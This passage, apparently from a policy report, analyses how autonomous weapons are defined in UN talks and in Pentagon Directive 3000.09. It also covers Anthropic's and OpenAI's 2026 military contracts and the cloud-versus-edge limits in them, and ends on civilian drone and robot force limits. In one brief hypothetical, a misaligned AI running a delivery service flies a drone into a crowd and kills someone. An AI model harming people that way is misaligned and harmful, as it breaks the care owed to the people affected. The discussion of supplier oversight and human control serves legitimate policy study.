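The word "select" caused more disagreement. Armies have long used fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves to a target a person has picked. Several governments wanted to leave these out of the definition, and sub-paragraph A exempts them. But the ICRC feared that a "specific group of targets" might mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. A commander could then send a weapon to hunt tanks across a wide area for days, and it would not count as autonomous. Pakistan called this kind of weapon "the paradigm case" of what the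 group had met to discuss.

The ICRC suggested "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to pick every member of the group. Russia would not accept that word order. Instead, on 4 September, In den Bosch put an understanding on the record of the United Nations meeting. Under it, a specific group is one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular military formation. The exemption does not apply if the system decides which members of a class to attack. This sensibly answers the ICRC's worry, but it relies on a spoken explanation that later negotiators could dispute.

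Brazil objected to the time that could pass between choosing a target and striking it. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds its target, might search for hours or days after an operator has chosen the target, and by then the target may be parked beside a school. To address this, the chair's draft of 31 August required the attackers to determine the moment of engagement as well.

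### Lethal, and capable of it

The word "lethal" comes from the group's mandate, and states disagreed about how much it should limit the definition. Russia wanted the definition to require the death of a person, arguing that it would otherwise cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which was not the group's subject. India, Israel, South Korea and the United States also wanted the definition's main sentence to mention lethality, and India and Israel proposed the words "with lethal force".

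Panama, Ireland, Switzerland and Austria opposed this or wanted no further narrowing. The law of armed conflict has no category of lethal weapons, and it protects civilians from injury as well as death. Panama's delegate told the United Nations session that a civilian attacked by an autonomous weapon might lose a limb and survive. Norway pointed out that if lethality meant an actual death, nobody could tell whether a weapon met the definition until someone had fired it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would remove the word altogether, because lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon.

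The main sentence of the adopted text includes "loss of life", but sub-paragraph B and the phrase "is capable of" limit its effect. The chair recorded the understanding that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement, so a weapon that could kill is covered even if it never does.

India and Israel wanted "designed to" in place of a test of capability, and China proposed that the weapons be both designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Israel argued that other definitions of weapons are based on design because it shows what a weapon is for. The convention's Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, which it defines as those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. Shells filled with white phosphorus can cause terrible burns, but many armies buy them to make smoke, so they arguably fall outside that definition. Norway called design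 intent "a very fickle thing to prove" and added that most weapons are designed to have some physical effect, not specifically to kill. The chair recorded that neither the purpose of a system's design nor its primary function matters.

Capability is the better test for separation, since a machine can be dangerous whatever its designers intended. But it is hard to reconcile with sub-paragraph A. A Patriot battery always has the capability because of its automatic mode, but in semi-automatic mode the exemption for specific targets probably applies. Whether the battery met the definition would then depend on which mode its crew had selected.

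### Four test cases

Many warships carry a gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. This gun probably falls within the definition. The gun, radar and computer operate together, and the crew has chosen a category of target rather than a particular missile. The doubtful element is loss of life, since a missile has nobody on board. If the gun's software could never accept any other target, its owner could argue that it is not capable of killing in the way the definition requires. But the Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile, and a gun that can make the same mistake can kill a pilot.

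Czechia warned the United Nations session against automatically covering defences like this. Norway thought including them would do no harm, because they raise few concerns about human control. That is true as long as the definition only marks out a subject for discussion. But if a rule required a person to approve every shot by every weapon the definition covers, the ship would lose its defence, so in this case the definition is too broad to use for separation.

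The next case is an armed drone that doesn't choose its own targets. A computer at a base studies video, picks out a lorry and sends its position to the drone, which flies there and attacks. The definition covers the pair, because together they pick and attack the target without a person choosing it. The June wording would probably have covered them too, since the drone can't attack without a position, and France told the United Nations session that it read that wording as applying whether or not the components are in one place. The two wordings differ on parts further out in the network. Suppose the video came from a town's traffic cameras. The drone and computer could have used other pictures, so the cameras weren't necessary to the weapon, but they were operating together with it at the time. On Sari's reading, they might count as part of it.

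Suppose an AI system running a delivery service flies one of its drones into a crowd and kills someone. The system has identified, selected and engaged a target with no help from a person. Yet paragraph 25 requires a weapon, and a delivery drone is not one in the ordinary sense. A lawyer could argue that the AI turned the drone into a weapon by using it as one, but then nobody could apply the definition until after the attack. The chair excluded purpose from the test of capability, but deciding what counts as a weapon still involves purpose, because people usually recognise weapons by what someone made them for or did with them. The convention also applies only to armed conflict, so it would not cover a peacetime attack even if the drone counted as a weapon. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about misaligned AI, which could do harm with any machine it controlled.

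In the last case, software proposes 50 buildings to bomb, an officer approves the list, and aircraft carry out the strikes. The system falls outside the definition because the people deciding on the attack have determined the specific targets. In principle that is the right result, because a person has authorised each strike. But the chair's understanding refers to targets that the personnel "have themselves determined", and an officer who approves 50 buildings in a minute, perhaps through automation bias, has arguably determined none of them. Paragraph 25 does not require a minimum time for the decision or independent information, so a government could take a weapon out of the definition by adding a button for an officer to approve its targets.

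### The Red Cross proposals

A definition based on function treats a gun that shoots down missiles much like one that finds and shoots people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding rules that depend on the target. "CCW" refers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

One proposal would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that echoes the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. It would also prohibit those whose target profile, the pattern that sensor data must match before the weapon attacks, represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. For example, the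 weapon would have to detect that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender and is therefore no longer a lawful target. The ICRC also expects that the weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

The other proposal would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The law also permits attacks on ordinary objects that have become military through their use, purpose or location, but their status can change quickly. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service. A weapon programmed in the morning to attack the bus could kill ordinary passengers that afternoon, whereas a tank is unlikely to become a civilian object so quickly.

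Together these rules would sort the test cases better than function alone. The ship's gun could keep firing at missiles without approval. The drone could attack the lorry only if the lorry was a military vehicle, and no one could lawfully use a gun that fired at anyone who crossed a fence.

According to the ICRC, earlier drafts would have restricted the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 had a looser restriction, to "military objects", which the group's later drafts dropped. Sri Lanka and the Holy See both asked the group to prohibit targeting people. Norway observed that many delegations had advocated an outright ban on this, but that it was not the only view.

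Resistance to both additions comes from a broader disagreement about new law. The ICRC intends its rules to go beyond existing law, while several governments would accept only a text that does not. Existing law already allows armies to attack enemy soldiers, and a bus or bridge that the enemy is using for military purposes. A critic could add that limiting autonomous weapons to attacking tanks and warships would give an army a reason to move its ammunition in civilian lorries. The ICRC could fairly answer that a person could still choose to attack those lorries.

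### The case against binding rules

Russia made the fullest general case against further restrictions at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations review conference. It holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and it sees no convincing argument for restricting them further in advance. It expects these weapons to reduce war's harm to civilians. Russia accepts that humans should control them but thinks each state should decide how.

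The United States has long made a similar humanitarian argument. In a 2018 working paper for the same expert group, it argued that automated targeting could spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. At the 2026 session, it focused on the wording of the definition.

Türkiye objected partly on legal grounds. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it told the United Nations session that most of the obligations under discussion had not become customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. A rule becomes customary law only when states follow it consistently and believe the law requires them to. Türkiye also did not want the text to restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code.

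Its practical objection, which bears directly on separation, is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and a weapon that must then wait for approval may be useless or defenceless. This is probably the best military argument for autonomy, but it does not refute paragraph 25, because a person can choose a specific target before launch and let the weapon fly there without a link. Jamming does prevent a new decision after launch, which matters most when the target moves or the weapon searches for a long time.

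Russia is right that existing law applies to these weapons, but that law does not explicitly require a person to approve an attack. If every state chooses its own form of control, one may require a human in the loop while its neighbour lets one supervisor watch a hundred drones. Bangladesh answered the opponents in their own terms, telling the United Nations session that arms control is "a calculation of security" and that states limit weapons when doing so makes them safer than keeping the weapons would.

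Opposition to binding rules had already shaped the September report. In den Bosch told the United Nations session on 3 September that he had removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things, and later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

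### The November 2026 decision

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Partway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported wide support for binding rules, but this was not enough because the parties decide by consensus.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the week using reporting by Politico and NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Ireland,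 Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted more, but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared ending with nothing.

On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument based on international humanitarian law, and gave the expert group until 2028 to report. According to Politico, the decision does not mention binding rules, so states could still make the rules optional. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to American and Russian opposition. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. For now, paragraph 25 is not binding, and each government decides which of its weapons may select their own targets.

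## Where the model runs in the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on weapons that select their own targets. In early 2026 the Pentagon negotiated with two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, over whether a supplier could set further limits by contract. One proposal based the limits on where the model ran. It allowed a model to do almost any military work from a distant data centre (the cloud), but not to run on the weapon itself (edge deployment).

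In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The documents cover uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to the Department of Defense as the Department of War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, this is a secondary name that the department uses under an executive order of September 2025.

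### Who selects the target

The current text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but its design lets a person step in and stop it. In this case the human is on the loop.
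- A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and prioritize possible targets, decide when to fire, and steer itself to the target the operator chose. A specific group means a particular formation, not a whole class of targets, as in the later United Nations definition.

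The first definition depends on what a weapon can do, while the third depends on what somebody intends it to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A new order could take the person out of the loop without any change to the machine. However, the directive forbids commanders to use a weapon this way without specific approval.

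Most autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon each time. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided they fire only at equipment
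- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a drone's radio.

The exemption for defending bases suits weapons like the Patriot in automatic mode, and it is sensible where nobody has time to approve each shot. But exempt weapons skip the senior review, where officials check a weapon's risk to people and objects that aren't targets. According to Hawley, a Patriot in automatic mode destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and a legal review.

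The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, recorded in AGORA, covers notification of these waivers.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms, even though some of these are dangerous. For example, it would not cover a driverless military lorry, however heavy, unless someone armed it.

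### Judgment without a loop

The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version defines "appropriate levels". A commander who studies an area, sets a boundary and a time limit, and then switches on a weapon has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if the weapon chooses every target.

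Even senior officers have misunderstood the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, corrected the mistake in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, explaining that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that did not appear in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision doesn't use the phrase either. Breaking Defense found that the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group but imposed no major new limits on developing these weapons.

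One can reasonably argue for a flexible standard, because a ship's gun firing at missiles needs a different kind of control from an aircraft attacking a building. The directive relies on realistic testing, trained operators and limits on where and for how long a weapon may attack. A weapon that can't finish an attack within those limits must stop or get more input from an operator. These precautions could prevent many accidents, but they don't keep AI decisions apart from weapons, because a weapon can still strike a target that no person has authorised.

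CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was worried about a rapid update, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon is in a hurry to field these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

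### Anthropic's exception

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wanted to keep two uses of the company's Claude models out of its Pentagon contracts. One was fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack their targets automatically. The other was mass domestic surveillance. The talks finally collapsed over surveillance, according to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*.

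Amodei's main reason for the weapons exception was that current frontier AI systems were, he wrote, "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

An exception on this ground is justified only until the models are good enough, but the statement gives no error rate or test for deciding when they are. Amodei also wrote that these weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, which did not yet exist. A more accurate model would not provide those by itself.

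The word "entirely" makes Anthropic's exception narrow. A weapon that picks its own targets while a human supervises counts as autonomous under the directive, but the exception probably doesn't cover it, because the supervisor can still stop the weapon. Anthropic was therefore asking for much less than the separation of AI decisions from weapons.

The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to drop its safeguards. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Atlantic that the Pentagon would promise not to use the models for fully autonomous killing but qualify the promise with phrases like "as appropriate". On the last day of talks, the Pentagon offered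 to remove those words.

### OpenAI's cloud-only contract

OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, and published part of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language is weaker. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

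That condition matters because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target. Unless another law or policy does, the clause has little effect on an autonomous weapon that has passed its senior review. The clause would probably apply to nuclear weapons, since American policy on them calls for positive human actions.

In response to concerns that the government might relax its rules, OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they exist today. In the published extract, the sentence about testing cites the directive by date, but the clause about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. Even if OpenAI is right and today's rules continue to bind the Pentagon, they do not require a human in the loop.

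The company has other safeguards besides the clause. It runs its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Its security-cleared engineers and researchers work with the government and, it says, stay "in the loop", although it doesn't claim that they approve individual strikes. It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It also supplies the models only through the cloud, and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment".

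This argument has some merit. A weapon that depends on a data centre stops receiving instructions when the connection fails, so it can't operate for days on its own behind enemy lines. The supplier can also check where a model runs much more easily than what an officer is thinking. While the model stays in the cloud, OpenAI can update its classifiers. If the Pentagon copied the model onto ten thousand drones, OpenAI would have little chance of knowing how it was used.

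But OpenAI's argument uses "autonomous" to mean independent of a data centre, while the directive uses it to mean independent of an operator. A weapon can rely on a data centre for every decision and still be autonomous in the directive's sense, if no person takes part in those decisions.

### A wall or a gradient

Someone had already suggested to Anthropic that running Claude in the cloud could end the impasse. According to The Atlantic, the Pentagon would have promised to keep Claude out of the weapons themselves. Claude might pull together intelligence before an operation, but it would not decide to kill. Anthropic rejected the proposal, reasoning that in modern military networks the boundary between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient".

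The Atlantic's source gave two reasons. First, drones can now belong to mesh networks, in which many machines pass data to one another, and those networks can include cloud data centres. Second, the military will want to keep drones connected to its most powerful models as much as possible, because a better connection makes them more capable. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the article, adds that one aim of the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability is to move computing closer to the fighting. The source thought that a model making battlefield decisions from a server in Virginia raised nearly the same ethical problem as a model running in the war zone.

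All of this comes from a single unnamed person whose account favours Anthropic, but the technical point doesn't depend on trusting that person. A computer at a regional base, another in a command vehicle and a third on a larger aircraft may all sit between a server in Virginia and a chip in a drone. A contract that permits only the cloud has to specify which of these count as the cloud, and OpenAI's published extract contains no definition.

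### A drone with a distant model

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers. A small onboard computer keeps the drone level and steers it around trees. The drone sends its video over a radio link to a large model in a data centre a thousand kilometres away. The model picks out a launcher and sends back its position, and the drone flies there and attacks.

A drone has to avoid a tree within a fraction of a second, so the software that does this must run on board. Choosing a target, the one decision that makes a weapon autonomous, can often wait a second or two for a reply, so a cloud model is well suited to it.

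The army could involve a person in three ways:

| Arrangement | Under Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's exception | Model only in the cloud? | Separation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model picks the target and nobody watches | Autonomous | Forbids it | Yes | No |
| The model picks the target and a supervisor can stop the attack | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Probably allows it | Yes | No |
| The model suggests a target and an operator orders the attack | Semi-autonomous | Allows it | Yes | Yes |

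The location test gives the same result in all three cases, so it can't distinguish a weapon that chooses for itself from one that waits for an order. A ban on edge deployment would also block some harmless uses, such as a medic carrying a translation model on a tablet in a place with no signal.

In the first arrangement, senior officials have approved the type of weapon, and a commander has chosen the valley and the time. The model selects which vehicle to destroy, and if it mistakes a farmer's trailer for a launcher, nobody will correct it. OpenAI's contract clause would probably not prevent this, because no policy requires human control over that choice. OpenAI's red line would forbid the mission, and its classifiers or staff might detect the mission and stop it. That protection would depend on OpenAI staying vigilant and being willing to confront a customer, regardless of how far away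 the data centre is.

The directive also doesn't make clear whether the drone and the data centre count as one weapon, as they would under the United Nations definition. It leaves the term "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary. If a lawyer counted only the drone, it would fit neither main category. It wouldn't be autonomous, because it didn't select the target, or semi-autonomous, because no operator selected the target either. CSIS would update the definition to count the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, which would close this gap.

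The third arrangement is true separation, provided the operator has the time and information to refuse. Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the directive in 2023. ChinaTalk's interview with him, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, summarises the real danger as less killer drones than "generals over-trusting their dashboards". Neither a cloud-only rule nor Anthropic's exception would reduce that over-trust.

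### When the link is jammed

If the enemy jams the radio link before the model has chosen a target, a drone with no other source of targets can only circle, land or fly home. In that case the cloud-only rule prevents an attack, but so would any fault in the radio, and the rule has no effect while the link works.

If the model has already sent a position, the drone may be able to finish the attack by itself. The supervisor's stop signal in the second arrangement won't arrive, so the supervisor goes from being on the loop to being out of the loop. OpenAI couldn't intervene either.

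The directive partly covers this case. It lists jamming among the causes of weapon failure, and it requires that operators of an operator-supervised weapon be able to end an attack even after a failure. A drone that nobody can stop when it is jammed therefore arguably doesn't qualify as operator-supervised. But the directive also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so a drone that can still finish its attack within its time and area limits doesn't obviously have to turn back.

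The army would most likely respond by giving the drone a smaller onboard model that takes over target selection when the link drops. This would still meet OpenAI's cloud-only condition, because the large model would stay in the cloud. But the weapon would now be fully autonomous even by OpenAI's definition, and a less capable model would be choosing the targets. Jamming gives every army a reason to build such a drone, and a supplier's rule about its own model doesn't prevent an army from installing one from another source.

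Separation would require a drone that attacks only after a person orders it to attack a specific target, and that abandons the search if it loses contact before receiving that order. Jamming would then prevent some attacks, mainly those against mobile launchers.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon objected to these particular limits and to a supplier having any veto. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote on X that Amodei wanted "to try to personally control the US Military". Apart from the insult, there is a serious democratic argument against a supplier's veto. Americans can vote out a president or a member of Congress who sets bad rules for war, but not the head of a software company.

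Amodei (2026) accepted much of this in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. But somebody has to decide, perhaps in the middle of an operation, whether a particular use falls inside an exception. According to Scientific American, a Pentagon official argued that the restrictions left grey areas and were unworkable.

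Missile defence is the best example. Michael told Pirate Wires that it needs automation, and that AI might distinguish a decoy from a warhead or choose which weapon to fire. He said Anthropic was amenable to these uses. Its willingness makes the company look reasonable, but also supports Michael's complaint, because a general can't plan around permissions that a supplier grants one case at a time.

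The limit to lawful use is a weak safeguard because no general American statute requires a person to approve each target. In practice, the limits come from Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon writes that directive, can waive its senior review and is now rewriting it. "Any lawful use" therefore comes close to meaning any use the Pentagon permits itself. Congress could change this. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes draft legislation on autonomous weapons and the uncertainty over whether the full Congress would pass it.

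The government's right to decide what is lawful also doesn't oblige a company to sell it everything that is lawful. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was "to cancel the contract". Amodei had also acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose suppliers who shared its views. If the dispute had ended with a cancelled contract, both sides would have kept their principles.

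### Two courts

Instead, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* described the label as "historically reserved for US adversaries". The company challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

On 27 August 2026 District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she found the government wanted to make a public example of the company and had acted without "any articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". CDR Salamander's blog post *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026) quotes CNN's summary of her legal grounds, which were that the government had retaliated against protected speech,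 violating the First Amendment, and had denied Anthropic the process that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it.

Government lawyers had told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This may be a good reason to be wary of a supplier, but it is an equally good reason to be wary of letting such a model choose targets, because the directive depends on the Pentagon's ability to test its weapons.

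On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the designation reasonable after Anthropic refused to allow certain uses, including autonomous weapons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

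Katsas's worry is fair, since troops who have planned around a model could die if it refuses an instruction halfway through. But it applies to OpenAI's contract too. OpenAI keeps full control of its safety software and can update it while the Pentagon is using the model. Cloud deployment is attractive as a safeguard because it lets the company interrupt a forbidden use, but that same ability could also disrupt a military operation during a battle. The Pentagon accepted that risk from OpenAI, which had agreed to let it use the model for all lawful purposes.

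Under the appeals court's ruling, a company that refuses to let the Pentagon use its models in autonomous weapons risks losing its military business, so other suppliers have less reason to insist on such a limit. Neither court had to decide whether AI may select targets. Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to review the decision. On 10 September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had already left the company.

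## Energy and force limits for small drones and workplace robots

The Pentagon's negotiations with its suppliers depended on words such as "edge" and "autonomous", which each side could interpret differently. Civilian rules for small drones and factory robots instead set limits in grams, joules and newtons, which an inspector can measure. The people who wrote these rules were thinking of accidents, such as a drone's battery failing above a street or a robot arm swinging into the worker beside it. The limits are precise but cover only some of the ways a machine can hurt someone.

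### How hard a drone may hit

A moving object carries energy E = ½mv² joules, where m is its mass in kilograms and v is its speed in metres per second. Lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule.

American rules sort drones that fly over people into categories. MTSU's *Task E. Operations Over People* explains that Category 1 covers drones that weigh 250 grams (0.55 pounds) or less with everything on board. Heavier drones have to meet an injury standard. For Category 2, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires that any injury a drone causes be less severe than one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules) on impact. *Category 3 operations*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets the threshold at 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules), but Category 3 drones may not fly over open-air crowds and may linger only over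 bystanders who are on a closed site and know about the flight.

The thresholds are expressed as energy but limit injury, so a foam drone that crumples on impact can have well over 15 joules of kinetic energy and still qualify for Category 2. The rules also forbid exposed rotor blades that would cut skin. The FAA (2021) compared its reasoning to that of road-safety regulators, who noted that facial cuts from car windows are relatively minor injuries but can be disfiguring.

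The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) divides drones into classes. The lightest class, C0, covers drones under 250 grams, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2019). According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, a drone can qualify for the next class, C1, if it weighs less than 900 grams including its payload, or if it transmits less than 80 joules to a human head when it hits at terminal velocity, the steady speed of a long fall. The text from the Council of the EU also limits C1 drones to 19 metres per second in level flight. A C0 drone may fly over bystanders, but the pilot of a C1 drone must plan to avoid flying over them. Neither class may fly over a crowd.

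A 250-gram drone flying at 19 metres per second carries ½ × 0.25 × 19², or about 45 joules. That is three times the figure in the Category 2 test, yet the United States admits the same drone to Category 1 on weight alone. A 900-gram drone at that speed carries 162 joules, twice the European figure for a blow to the head. A drone seldom delivers all its energy to the person it hits, because it bends, breaks or glances off, so these mismatches are smaller than they look. Weight limits are also practical, a merit Schuett would recognise, because a police officer can apply one with kitchen scales.

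A baseball thrown at 25 metres per second, which a keen amateur can manage, also carries about 45 joules. A professional's fastball carries about 130, and a bullet from a .22 rifle carries about 140 as it leaves the barrel. Most batters hit by a fastball get a bruise, but the bullet can kill because it concentrates nearly the same energy on a spot six millimetres wide. Energy is therefore a fair guide to injury only among objects of roughly similar shape and hardness, such as the .22 bullet and a 9 mm pistol bullet, which carries about 500 joules and is more dangerous. Small drones are similar enough to one another for the regulators' purposes, as long as they carry nothing dangerous.

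### What the payload adds

Limits on mass or impact are almost no help in judging how dangerous an armed drone is. One gram of TNT releases about 4,184 joules, so the 250-gram drone's kinetic energy equals the energy in about a hundredth of a gram of TNT. If 50 of the drone's 250 grams were TNT, it would carry about 209,000 joules and still meet the weight limit. Not all of that energy would reach a person nearby, but a blast and its fragments can kill at a distance, which a falling drone can't.

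Explosives are only the most obvious example. A few grams of a nerve agent are dangerous despite having no explosive energy. A hovering drone has no kinetic energy, but an airliner that meets it on approach at 70 metres per second hits it with about 600 joules, because collision energy depends on relative speed. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), an article by the law firm Mintz, mentions that police arrested two people in December 2024 for flying a drone dangerously close to Boston's Logan airport, a case in which the danger came from the drone's location.

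Regulators have added other rules to address this. European drones in these classes may not carry dangerous goods or drop anything, and a 2018 American law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA authorises it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) requires operators to register if their drone can transfer more than 80 joules to a person, or if its operation presents risks to privacy, personal data, security or the environment, so a camera can bring a drone under the rule even if its impact energy is low.

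The thresholds are also based on the assumption that impacts are accidental. A drone that fails in flight usually lands on grass or tarmac, and if it hits someone, it may well hit a shoulder. A person or an AI system trying to hurt someone would aim for the eyes, or for a cyclist in traffic, and could send a thousand drones that are each below the thresholds.

The rules keep a person involved, though less closely than separation requires. American rules make a remote pilot responsible for each flight and require that the pilot be able to direct the aircraft. The EU bars autonomous flight, defined as flight in which the pilot cannot intervene, from the category that contains C0 and C1. Software may therefore fly the drone while the pilot watches. The human is on the loop for both a 200-gram toy and a 20-kilogram aircraft, and the energy thresholds mainly affect where each may fly.

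### Robot arms without fences

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences. Newer collaborative robots share a workspace with people, and in 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a specification for them, ISO/TS 15066. Its content is now part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO 10218 has two parts, one covering the robot and the other its installation, and ISO published revised versions of both in February 2025.

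IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists the ways the standard lets people and robots work together. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops as that person approaches. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people if the force of contact stays within set limits, so these robots usually work without fences.

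With power and force limiting, nobody has to approve each movement of the arm, because no movement it can make should hurt anyone. This is attractive for AI because the limit holds whatever the software commands, provided a separate safety controller enforces it and the AI can't alter that controller. The 2025 revision accordingly added cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety, as The Robot Report noted.

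The new edition also sorts robots into two classes by the total mass of each arm, its maximum force and its maximum speed, according to IDEC, which makes safety switches. Small, weak and slow robots go into Class I and face lighter requirements for their control systems. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II.

### Deriving the speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. To program a robot, an engineer has to convert these into a speed limit, using the specification's model of the body as a spring.

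1. The robot, with effective mass m_R, approaches a part of the body with effective mass m_H at relative speed v. The energy available to compress the body is ½μv². Here μ is the "reduced mass", 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H), which is always less than the lighter of the two masses.
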